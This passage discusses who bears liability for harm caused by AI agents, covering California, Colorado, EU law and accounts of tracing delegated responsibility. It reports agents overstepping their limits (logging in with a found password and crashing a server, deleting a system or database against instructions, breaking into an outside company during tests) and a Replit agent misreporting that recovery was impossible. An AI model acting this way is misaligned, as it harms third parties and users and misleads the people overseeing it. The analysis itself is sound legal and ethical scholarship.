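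Under the new law, the developer of the agent that found a stray password and crashed a supplier's server could not defend itself by saying that the agent had decided to log in. It could still argue that it had tested the agent on many restricted websites and that nobody could have foreseen the login. If the court agreed, a negligence claim against the developer would probably fail. The law therefore stops companies from shifting responsibility to a model but leaves the responsibility gap open. The barred defense and the permitted one may also be hard to separate in practice, because a developer's best evidence that a harm was unforeseeable may be that the agent chose a method nobody had given it.

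Companies can still blame another person. Medsker and Virmani describe how Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, responded to a defect in one of the company's services in December 2025 by deleting the whole working system to rebuild it. This caused a 13-hour outage for customers in mainland China. Amazon called it "user error" because an engineer had broader permissions than they should have had. California's law would not bar that argument. A court would have to decide whether the engineer was at fault or, as Medsker and Virmani think, was a convenient person to blame for something no human had time to stop.

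### Who bears a loss of $100,000?

Liability rules have to settle both whether a party owes anything and how much the victim can collect from it.

The main choice is between fault-based liability, where a party pays only if it was careless or intended the harm, and strict liability, where it pays regardless of fault.

When several parties are liable, the law also needs a rule for dividing the damages. Proportionate liability limits each party's payment to its share of the fault. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole loss from any one of them, and that party can then try to recover the others' shares.

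The difference matters most when somebody cannot pay. Suppose a small firm, the deployer, used a larger developer's model to build the agent that crashed the server, and a shop was using the agent. The supplier lost $100,000. A court finds all three careless and assigns 20 per cent of the fault to the developer, 50 per cent to the deployer and 30 per cent to the shop, but the deployer is bankrupt and pays nothing. The last three rows of the table assume instead that nobody was careless.

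| Rule | Developer bears | Shop bears | Supplier bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-based and proportionate | $20,000 | $30,000 | $50,000 |
| Fault-based, joint and several (supplier collects from the developer) | $70,000 | $30,000 | $0 |
| Fault-based, with the deployer's share divided between the other two in proportion to their fault | $40,000 | $60,000 | $0 |
| Fault-based, but nobody was careless | $0 | $0 | $100,000 |
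| Strict liability for the developer, and nobody was careless | $100,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Strict liability for the bankrupt deployer alone, and nobody was careless | $0 | $0 | $100,000 |

In the second row, the developer first pays the supplier $100,000 and then recovers $30,000 from the shop. It cannot recover the deployer's $50,000 share. If the supplier had collected from the shop instead, the shop would have been left with $80,000 of the loss and the developer with $20,000. Who ends up paying does not change the court's finding that the developer was 20 per cent at fault.

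Joint and several liability protects the supplier first and lets the careless parties argue about the rest. That seems reasonable, because somebody has to bear the deployer's $50,000 and the supplier did nothing wrong. The supplier had never heard of either company, while the developer chose to do business with the deployer and could have required it to buy insurance. The rule can still look unfair to the developer, which may pay several times its share because it has money, and the developer might respond by refusing to license its model to small firms.

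Strict liability protects the injured person when nobody was careless, but only if the liable party can pay. A legislature that made small deployers strictly liable, without requiring them to carry insurance, might achieve very little.

### Colorado's division of fault

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) divides fault for biased decisions. It covers automated tools that influence important decisions about jobs, housing, loans, insurance and similar matters, and it replaces a broader 2024 law that never took effect. In May 2026, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that a legal challenge by xAI might delay the new law, but on 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave the law's start date as 1 January 2027.

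Under this law, the "developer" is the company that makes or sells the tool, and the "deployer" is the organisation that uses it to make decisions. The software firm in example B would be a developer and the employer a deployer. Either can be liable under the state's existing discrimination laws, and a court must divide the fault between them by how much each contributed to the violation. In *Mobley v. Workday*, by contrast, the judge first had to decide whether the vendor could count as the employers' agent.

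The Act does not create joint and several liability, but it preserves any that existing law permits. If the software firm went bankrupt, a rejected applicant might therefore be unable to collect the firm's share of the damages. Contract clauses that make the employer or the firm pay for the other's discrimination are generally void, so the stronger company cannot use them to shift its liability onto the weaker one. Either company can still buy insurance.

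The company that trained the underlying model may not be liable at all. It counts as a developer if it designed or marketed the model as part of such a tool, but not if another firm built the model into the tool without its "actual knowledge". This protects the company from liability for uses it didn't know about, but also gives it a reason not to ask what its customers are building. The software firm is similarly protected, since it is liable only for uses that it intended, advertised, contracted for or otherwise provided for.

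The Act may help applicants more by giving them information. An employer must announce that it uses such a tool and, within 30 days of rejecting someone, explain what part the tool played. The applicant can then ask for the tool's name, its developer and the kinds of personal data it used. In example B, the applicants would learn that a model had scored them, but not about the pattern involving names. Companies may also withhold trade secrets.

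A rejected applicant can also ask for a human review, to the extent "commercially reasonable". Medsker and Virmani warn that companies often treat human oversight as a legal shield, by making an employee approve whatever the system proposes. They think a reviewer needs enough information, enough time and the power to refuse. Colorado requires most of this. The reviewer must have training, look at the original evidence, avoid defaulting to the tool's answer and have authority to change the decision. But the Act sets no minimum time for a review, so an employer could give one person hundreds of cases a day and claim to have complied.

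Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties, and until 2030 companies will usually get 60 days to correct a violation before enforcement. The Act creates no new right for individuals to sue, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). An applicant who never receives the notice can complain to the attorney general, but would need another law to claim compensation.

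At the federal level, members of Congress have put forward proposals on AI developers' liability, but none of them is law.

### Defective software in the European Union

The European Union will soon make strict liability for software much clearer. Its revised Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 8 December 2026, while the 1985 rules continue to apply to older products. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) moved the cutoff from 9 December to 8 December. Member states must have national laws in place by 9 December 2026.

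The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) counts software as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider how any ability to keep learning affects it. This ability may therefore count against manufacturers, though Matthias thought it would excuse them.

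Victims also have several possible defendants. The maker of the finished product is liable even if the fault lies in a component, and a company that puts its own brand on a product counts as its maker. The component's maker can be liable too, and this probably includes the developer of a model that another firm builds into an app. These companies are jointly and severally liable, so a victim need not work out which of them caused the defect. If the maker is outside the EU, the victim can turn to the importer or another representative. A seller becomes liable itself if it cannot identify any of these companies, or its own supplier, within a month.

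A company also cannot limit its liability to the victim by contract, or reduce it because a third party helped cause the damage. If a missing filter made an image app defective, the app company could not reduce its payment on the grounds that a user had asked for the picture. But the victim's own fault can reduce the payment, which would leave some room for an argument like OpenAI's in the Raine case.

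Claimants can also prove their case more easily than under ordinary rules. Once a claim looks plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The company can try to rebut these presumptions. For a victim facing three companies that each hold part of the records, these rules may matter more than not having to prove fault.

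Even this strict liability has an exception that resembles a responsibility gap. A company is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under its control. A firm that skipped an ordinary test therefore cannot rely on its own ignorance, but a developer whose agent surprised every expert might succeed with this defence. Member states may remove the defence for certain products.

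### The AI Act and the directive that never came

The EU's AI Act gives each company in the supply chain its own duties, mainly to prevent harm. As adopted in 2024, it requires the developer of a general-purpose model to tell firms that build on it what the model can and cannot do. The software firm in example B would have to manage the risks of its hiring tool, check its data for bias and supply instructions. The employer would have to follow those instructions, assign a competent person to oversee the tool and tell applicants about it. The employer would take over the software firm's duties if it substantially changed the tool or sold it under its own name.

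Reed and colleagues defend this approach, arguing that regulators should assign duties according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. They would still give the main responsibility to the organisation using the AI. But they argue that making one party carry every duty would hold it liable for things it could neither know nor control. That is a good objection to a regulator fining a small employer for a flaw deep inside a model, but a weaker one to letting a victim collect from one company, because that company can claim against the others.

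The Act's duties take effect at different times. Those for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026) records that the Commission gained the power to enforce them, including by fines, on 2 August 2026. New transparency rules began the same day, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). But in June the Council gave final approval to changes that delayed the duties for high-risk systems such as hiring tools, as EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports. Medsker and Virmani, citing the original proposal, expect no meaningful enforcement until 2027 or 2028.

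A fine under the AI Act does not compensate victims. A breach of the Act could still help some of them claim compensation, because under the Product Liability Directive a court presumes that a product is defective if it violates mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the damage in question. Delaying those rules would also delay when victims can rely on this presumption.

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made fault-based claims under national law easier to prove, including some for losses that the product rules do not cover. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. In October, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament wanted liability rules back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, compared harmful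 AI to an exploding phone charger, for which people would hold the manufacturer liable. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act is already a full rulebook. Her reply does not address the complaint, because duties to prevent harm do not compensate people who are harmed anyway.

### Losses that nobody has to pay for

The charger comparison works best for injuries and fire damage to homes. The Product Liability Directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property unless it is used only for work, and the destruction or corruption of data that is never used for work. It does not cover purely financial losses, so it would not change the example in ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) of JPMorgan leaving customers to bear the losses caused by its AI agent.

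Most of the victims in the earlier examples would also get nothing from the directive. The supplier whose server crashed is a company, and only people can claim. The applicants in example B lost interviews, which the directive does not cover, so they would have to rely on discrimination law. The colleague in example A, shown in a fake nude picture that a user made, could claim only with a medical diagnosis, since humiliation alone is not enough. They might have a claim under privacy law, but without the directive's help with proof.

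Harm caused during testing may also fall outside the directive. In summer 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Jahangir reports that the Commission is looking into incidents in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic reached outside organisations during tests. Under the directive, a maker can avoid liability by proving that it never put its product on the market or into service, and courts may have to decide whether an internal test counts as putting it into service. Van Sparrentak wants new liability rules to cover testing and development. The case for this is strong, because the outside organisation never agreed to the test and gains nothing from it.

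Open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves, can leave a victim with only the user to sue. Suppose a hobbyist publishes an image model for free and a stranger runs it at home to make a fake nude. No app company is involved, and the hobbyist is not liable under the directive, which excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The user may be anonymous or have no money. If a company builds the same model into a paid app, however, the company is liable for the whole product.

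The exclusion is reasonable for volunteers, who might stop sharing useful software if liability for one download could ruin them. It is much harder to defend for a large company that releases a powerful model to attract customers, and the directive does not clearly exempt such a release. Member states may, but need not, set up compensation schemes for victims who have nobody to claim from, preferably without public money. A scheme funded by the industry would pay victims without identifying anyone who had done wrong.

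### Paying without explaining

That result would not satisfy everyone. Compensation helps people who have lost money and gives companies a reason to be careful, but a company can treat it as a business cost, and its insurer may pay. Air Canada told Moffatt that it had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot, which is some evidence of forward-looking responsibility. Neither that message nor the $812.02 award showed how the mistake had happened.

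Under strict liability, a company may never have to describe how it tested its product, because the victim need not prove carelessness. A fault-based claim makes that testing an issue in the case, but it is slower, costs more and is easier to lose. The disclosure rules in the Product Liability Directive help, but only for victims who go to court with a plausible claim, and a company that settles early may avoid disclosing anything.

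Records made at the time can help more than explanations produced later. Medsker and Virmani describe an agent on Replit, a coding platform, that deleted a customer's database in 2025 despite an instruction not to touch it. When the customer, Jason Lemkin, asked about recovering the data, the agent said that restoring an earlier version would not work, but he then recovered the data himself. Medsker and Virmani therefore want every agent to keep a tamper-proof log of the tools it used and the data it reached. A victim could check the company's explanation against this log, but someone from the company would still have to explain why it had given the agent permission to delete a database.

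## Does tracing delegated tasks show who should answer?

Tracing a harm means following it back through the people and things that contributed to it and recording what others had delegated to each. An agent's log is a good start, but an investigator would also record who built the agent, who gave it permission to use a database, and who was supposed to be watching it. Some writers think this record shows that responsibility belongs to the whole network. Others use it to find the people who decided to delegate.

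### Does responsibility belong to the network?

Kropp and Renner (2026), in *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility*, take the first view. They describe Noah, a boy whose case they put together from current clinical observations. He was at kindergarten when the COVID-19 pandemic began and learned to wash his hands conscientiously, and five years later he cannot stop. His family can now join a study of a wristband that measures his heart rate and how well his skin conducts electricity. When his stress rises, the wristband gives him a gentle impulse so he can use what he has learned in therapy before the urge to wash takes over.

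If the wristband misreads Noah, it is hard to say whose mistake that is. The engineers chose the sensors, the software may adjust its own thresholds, and the therapists understand little of how it processes the data. Drawing on actor-network theory, Kropp and Renner conclude that responsibility "cannot be attributed to discrete actors" and arises only within the network. They warn that each therapist, technician or parent may then assume that somebody else is taking responsibility, so they propose seven guidelines, which the table applies to the wristband.

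| Guideline | What it asks for in Noah's case |
|---|---|
| Revisability | Engineers can explain the design and change it as patients' needs change. |
| Social responsiveness | Developers think about where else people might use such a device, and in whose interest. |
| Internal and external coherence | Someone notices when the setting changes, for example when Noah's data move from a research server to a commercial cloud. |
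| Multicausality | Engineers keep checking what the wristband does when its two measurements contradict each other. |
| Unintended consequences | Noah and his therapists can still manage without the wristband. |
| Precaution | Specialists from several fields map possible side effects in advance. |
| Human-centred design | Designers ask whose freedom the device increases and whose it restricts. |

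These precautions are sensible, but each needs a person to carry it out, and the guidelines seldom specify who. Kropp and Renner write that they do not offer a definitive answer on how to organise responsibility.

Kropp and Renner's conclusion about the network also goes further than the case supports. A debt arises between two people, but only one of them owes it. Similarly, a therapist's duty to check that the wristband suits a child may exist only because of her relations with Noah, his parents and the clinic, but the duty can still be hers. Kropp and Renner come close to accepting this when they write that certain actors, none of them the AI, authorise the introduction of AI.

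### Responsibility that stays with the delegator

*Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems* (Porter, 2021) starts from delegation and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In one example, Jacinta is riding in a self-driving car when a small child runs into the road. Trees cast striped shadows across the road, and the car's sensors do not immediately detect the child. The car prompts Jacinta to take over too late, and it injures the child.

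Jacinta had no control over the car at that moment, but Porter does not accept this as an excuse. Anyone who delegates a task gives up control over how the delegate does it, and Jacinta chose to delegate the driving. Porter traces the injury back to three decisions. The engineers confirmed that they had prepared the car well enough to drive in a person's place, regulators approved it for the road, and Jacinta told it to go. Each of these people is open to moral judgement as if they had caused the injury personally, because the car was acting in their place and on their authority. This mainly means that they must justify their decision to delegate, so it is closer to answerability than to blame.

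Under Porter's separate test for blame, people who delegate to a machine are blameworthy if they were negligent, ignored moral questions such as who bears the risk, or had a purpose that did not justify the risk. By this test, Jacinta is to blame if she used the car merely for convenience. That seems too strict, because people who drive themselves to the supermarket also endanger children for convenience, and we do not usually blame the careful ones for an accident. If the car drove more safely than Jacinta, she could even be to blame under this test for choosing the safer option.

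Porter's defence is that machines impose a special kind of risk, since they may behave in ways nobody foresaw and their users may be unable to step in. This is a good reason to demand more care from people who delegate to machines, but not to blame those who took that care.

The three decisions are also harder to find for a generative model. In example B, where a recruiting assistant gives lower scores to applicants with certain names, the software firm prepared the assistant and the recruiter set it to work, but there may have been no regulator to approve it. The developer's position is also unclear. Porter would not count a computer scientist whose discovery ends up in a product, because the scientist did not prepare the system for that task. The developer of a general model could say the same about recruiting. But unlike the scientist, the developer released a model for other firms to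 build on, and they could predictably use it to judge job applications.

Porter observes that writers in Latour's tradition, such as Waelbers in 2009, tend to describe delegation more as the source of the responsibility problem than as its solution. If delegating to things keeps producing results nobody intended, making people imagine those results beforehand may be more useful than looking for a culprit afterwards. The two approaches are compatible. The car's engineers had a duty to consider how shadows might affect a sensor, and after the accident the child's family can ask whether they did.

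### People and things as mere means

Latour gives a moral reason for tracing in *Morality and Technology*. He considers where the hammer on his workbench came from. Its metal came from mines in the Ruhr and its handle from an oak in the Ardennes. It was assembled in a German factory and sold from a van. Latour calls this "folding", because the hammer brings together distant places and times in one object, though someone hammering in a nail can ignore them all.

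Kant held that we should never treat people merely as means. Latour extends this worry to everything that a technology draws in, and asks whether we have treated even the oak only as a future handle. His more serious example is nuclear waste. He can switch on his computer without thinking about the power stations that supply it, or he can ask where their waste will go. He writes that fifty years earlier the French could treat the people living near a proposed burial site as a means to the national interest, but that someone now has to approach them politely.

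For Latour, the moral task is to keep these foldings reversible, so that people can still find out what a technology has drawn in and reconsider it. He sees this concern in the demands for traceable products and for accountability, which he explains as the ability to describe what was done and evaluate the options.

This is a reason to trace a product's connections even when nothing has broken down and nobody has complained. The user in example A treated a colleague's photograph as raw material for a fake nude, and the app company may have thought of photographs only as user uploads. If the company had asked before launch whom its product might use as a means, it would have had to think about the people in the pictures.

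Latour says much less about how to choose among the people and things such a question brings up. He compares morality to pulling up the tracks in front of a high-speed train. If a company worried as much about the oak as about the colleague, it would never launch anything.

### A description does not say who should have acted

We can list every contributor to a harm without knowing which of them ought to have acted differently. Pironnet, in *Morality after Bruno Latour*, runs into this difficulty while using Latour's methods to study how the British Parliament makes laws. "All we do is describe," he says of the approach. He asks how a researcher who has listed the actants and traced their connections can tell what belongs to morality.

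His answer, which he takes from Latour's later work, is the scruple. The word comes from the Latin for a small sharp stone, the kind that slowed a Roman soldier when it got into his sandal. A scruple similarly slows people who are about to settle who or what will serve as a means. This describes moral doubt well, but people can doubt things that are all right. A researcher could follow a scruple all the way through Parliament without learning whether it was justified.

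The objection is correct, but tracing is still useful because we cannot say who should have acted until we know who could have. Suppose Noah's wristband misreads his stress because its designers had too few measurements from children. An investigator who traced the problem could find out who chose the data and whether anyone told the therapists about its limits. The investigator would then need a standard from medical ethics or law to conclude that the designers should have warned the therapists. People can argue about that standard, but they will argue more usefully once they know what the designers knew.

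### Where to stop

Another objection is that a network has no natural boundary. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract relationships between organisations from more than 13,000 public documents. Their map connects about 9,700 organisations and other actors. They define the supply chain as running from chip manufacturers and data labellers to the final users. It also contains loops, as when a company uses its customers' data to improve the model it sells them. An investigator who followed every link from one biased score could end up investigating much of the industry.

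The kind of harm usually narrows the search. If the head flies off Latour's hammer, we would ask the factory how it attached the head, not question whoever planted the oak. If we suspected illegal logging, we would go to the forest. Similarly, someone investigating the scores in example B can leave out the chip manufacturers, who could not have changed how the assistant treats names. Someone investigating what the developer paid its data workers would follow a different branch of the same network.

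Porter considers this objection too. An undetected error in making a semiconductor, far from the people who approved the car, might cause an accident. She stops tracing at the people who made the final decision at each of her three stages, and she expects them to take account of what others did earlier. She also suggests requiring these people to name themselves and document their decisions in advance, which would save an investigator much of the search.

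This is a workable place to stop unless a decision-maker relied on information that turns out to be false. In that case, an investigator should go a step further back. For example, if the semiconductor's manufacturer had known about the error and concealed it, the car's engineers could not have taken it into account.

### Equal entries and unequal power

A list with one line for each contributor can also hide how much power each has, as critics of the symmetry principle argue. In example B, the developer and the recruiter would each get a line, although the developer can change its model for all its customers at once and the recruiter cannot see the assistant's instructions.

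The remedy is to record how the contributors depend on one another. Cen and colleagues draw many of the relationships on their map as arrows from a supplier to the organisation that relies on it. They argue that such dependencies create power, because a few companies that control scarce computing resources, data or models can set the terms for everyone who needs them. An investigator can likewise note who could have changed the product, who could have refused to use it, and who had no real choice.

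Even a map like this omits private deals. It is also most detailed around the 36 model providers where the researchers began their search, so a company's many links may partly reflect where they looked. Organisations also decide what to publish about themselves, which gives powerful ones some influence over how much of their power the map shows.

Power alone does not settle who should answer, either. A leading chip manufacturer may have far more influence over the industry than the software firm in example B, but only the firm could have tested the scores.

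### What a trace can supply

With these precautions, tracing helps find contributors nobody had thought of. A rejected applicant would naturally suspect the recruiter. The applicant's lawyer might trace the score back to the software firm, and then to the employee who told the assistant to judge "suitability" without defining it.

An investigator can also find points where someone could have intervened. X's restrictions on Grok showed that X could have intervened earlier. After the filter blocked the user's first request in example A, the app company could have paused the account or sent the next attempt to a human reviewer. An investigator would find this missed chance in a record of the requests, but not in the user's motives or the finished picture.

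Tracing delegated tasks may be most useful when it reveals a task that nobody checked. Kropp and Renner fear that this will happen with Noah's wristband, because everyone involved may count on someone else to check. To find such tasks, an investigator can record who handed over each task, who or what performed it, and who checked the result. For the scoring in example B, there would be no checker to record.

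### Two practical forms of tracing

Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, follow the data that pass between organisations. Even a home thermostat may depend on data from a national weather service, which uses readings from thermometers owned by others. In one of their examples, a vendor used Amazon's facial recognition service to build proctoring software, which monitors students during exams. A student whom the software failed to recognise would probably complain to the university, and might never learn that Amazon was involved.

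They use the term "accountability horizon" for the limit of what one organisation can see. An organisation may know little about companies only one or two steps away. Large providers run their models on their own servers, so they keep control of a component that customers build into products but cannot inspect.

According to a review on Jotwell, a website where legal scholars discuss recent work, the paper shows that there is often no single entity that people can legitimately hold accountable. Cobbe and colleagues make the slightly more cautious claim that one organisation may sometimes be the right one to hold accountable, but that it has become much harder to identify.

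*LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviews 122 studies of accountability for applications built on language models. It sorts the records that each party can produce into four layers, which form a rough checklist. The table applies these layers to example B.

| Layer | Who answers | Records to ask for | What the applicants could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Developer | Model description and test reports | Whether the developer had tried hiring prompts with different names |
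| Application logic | Software firm | Instructions, reasons for the design, logs | How the firm defined "suitability", and whether it compared scores |
| Human oversight | Recruiter | Notes of reviews and approvals | Whether the recruiter read the applications as well as the scores |
| Governance and redress | Employer | Policies, division of roles, audits | Who was supposed to check the results, and where to complain |

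In every layer, Chaturvedi and colleagues look for records that let an outsider reconstruct a decision and that lead to a named party, and for monitoring that continues after the system's launch. Continued monitoring matters because companies often change a model or its instructions, so the system a regulator inspects may not be the one that runs the following week.

They also treat some apparently technical settings as decisions that someone has to justify. Suppose a medical chatbot's answer contains four claims and the clinical guidelines support three of them, so the answer scores 0.75. If the threshold for human review is 0.85, somebody will look at the answer, but if it is 0.7, nobody will. Under the framework, the firm that built the chatbot would have to record why it chose its threshold. A patient harmed by the fourth claim could then ask about that choice.

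These two forms of tracing have different weaknesses. Cobbe and colleagues explain why a supplier can go unnoticed, but they offer no concrete proposals for finding it. Chaturvedi and colleagues name the records to ask for, but they describe their framework as an unvalidated synthesis of other people's studies. They also found no shared way to measure whether human oversight works, so an employer could complete the third row of the table with reviews that were only a formality. It is probably best to map the supply chain first, to avoid missing anyone, and then use the layers to decide what to request from each party.

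### What goes missing without a trace

When people don't trace delegated tasks, they can overlook the companies that develop and provide the AI. In *Who Acts, Who Knows, Who Answers?*, Poudyal (2026) counted the parties named in the titles and abstracts of 366 papers on generative AI in universities. AI appeared 2,050 times, students 1,385, institutions 545 and educators 389, while the companies appeared only 25 times.

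Poudyal also found 166 expressions of obligation or answerability. Of these, 37 applied to institutions and policymakers, 20 to educators, 2 to providers and 33 to nobody in particular. The phrase "responsible AI" or its generative equivalent occurred 83 times, but it does not identify who is responsible for what. Similarly, a sentence such as "outputs should be verified" does not specify who should verify them or by what standard.

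When an account of harm leaves out providers, their decisions about training data, updates and access start to look like natural properties of AI. The duty to deal with the results then falls on the people the account still includes. For example, a university may tell students to check a chatbot's claims without giving them the sources or training to do so, while nobody asks the provider why the claims were so often wrong.

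The counts are a rough guide. Education researchers mostly study students and teachers, and an abstract has little room for anyone else, so the full papers may say more about providers. Poudyal also used simple word-matching rules, and no second researcher coded the material. Still, the abstracts mention AI about 80 times as often as they mention its providers, and a more careful count would probably not remove a difference of that size.

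According to Poudyal, a complete claim about responsibility specifies who is responsible, for what, what they must do, by what standard, to whom they owe a justification, and what happens if they fail. Tracing can help identify who is responsible and for what, but it cannot establish what they must do.

### The rule a trace needs

Poudyal suggests that responsibility should depend on control, which is also one of the four criteria that Reed and colleagues propose for assigning duties. Those criteria are sensible, but they could still leave a task unchecked if every party has a little control and a little knowledge, and each expects another to act. To prevent that, we need a rule about what happens to a duty when people delegate:

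Anyone who delegates a task, or supplies the thing that performs it, has a duty to check for harm they could reasonably expect. They can pass this duty only to someone who accepts it, can carry it out, and has no obvious reason to neglect it.

Without such a rule, people could get rid of a duty by dividing up the work. The rule is also fair to those who delegate, because they choose to do so and usually benefit.

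In example B, the software firm's contract might make employers responsible for detecting bias. An employer that has only a few vacancies and cannot see the assistant's instructions cannot detect bias, so the duty stays with the firm. In the Grok case, xAI could not pass the duty to check for consent on to users, because some of them had an obvious reason to neglect it.

Someone who has this duty must be able to explain how they carried it out, but they are not automatically to blame when harm occurs. For example, the developer whose agent crashed a supplier's server met this duty if its tests were thorough.

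Even a small firm that builds its product on a model it cannot inspect can test the outputs, ask the developer for its results, or decide not to sell a product it cannot check, so the rule is less hard on such a firm than it may seem. Under the rule, the firm could no longer reply that looking for harms was somebody else's job. The firm and its critics may still disagree about which harms it should have expected, and they cannot settle that by tracing alone.
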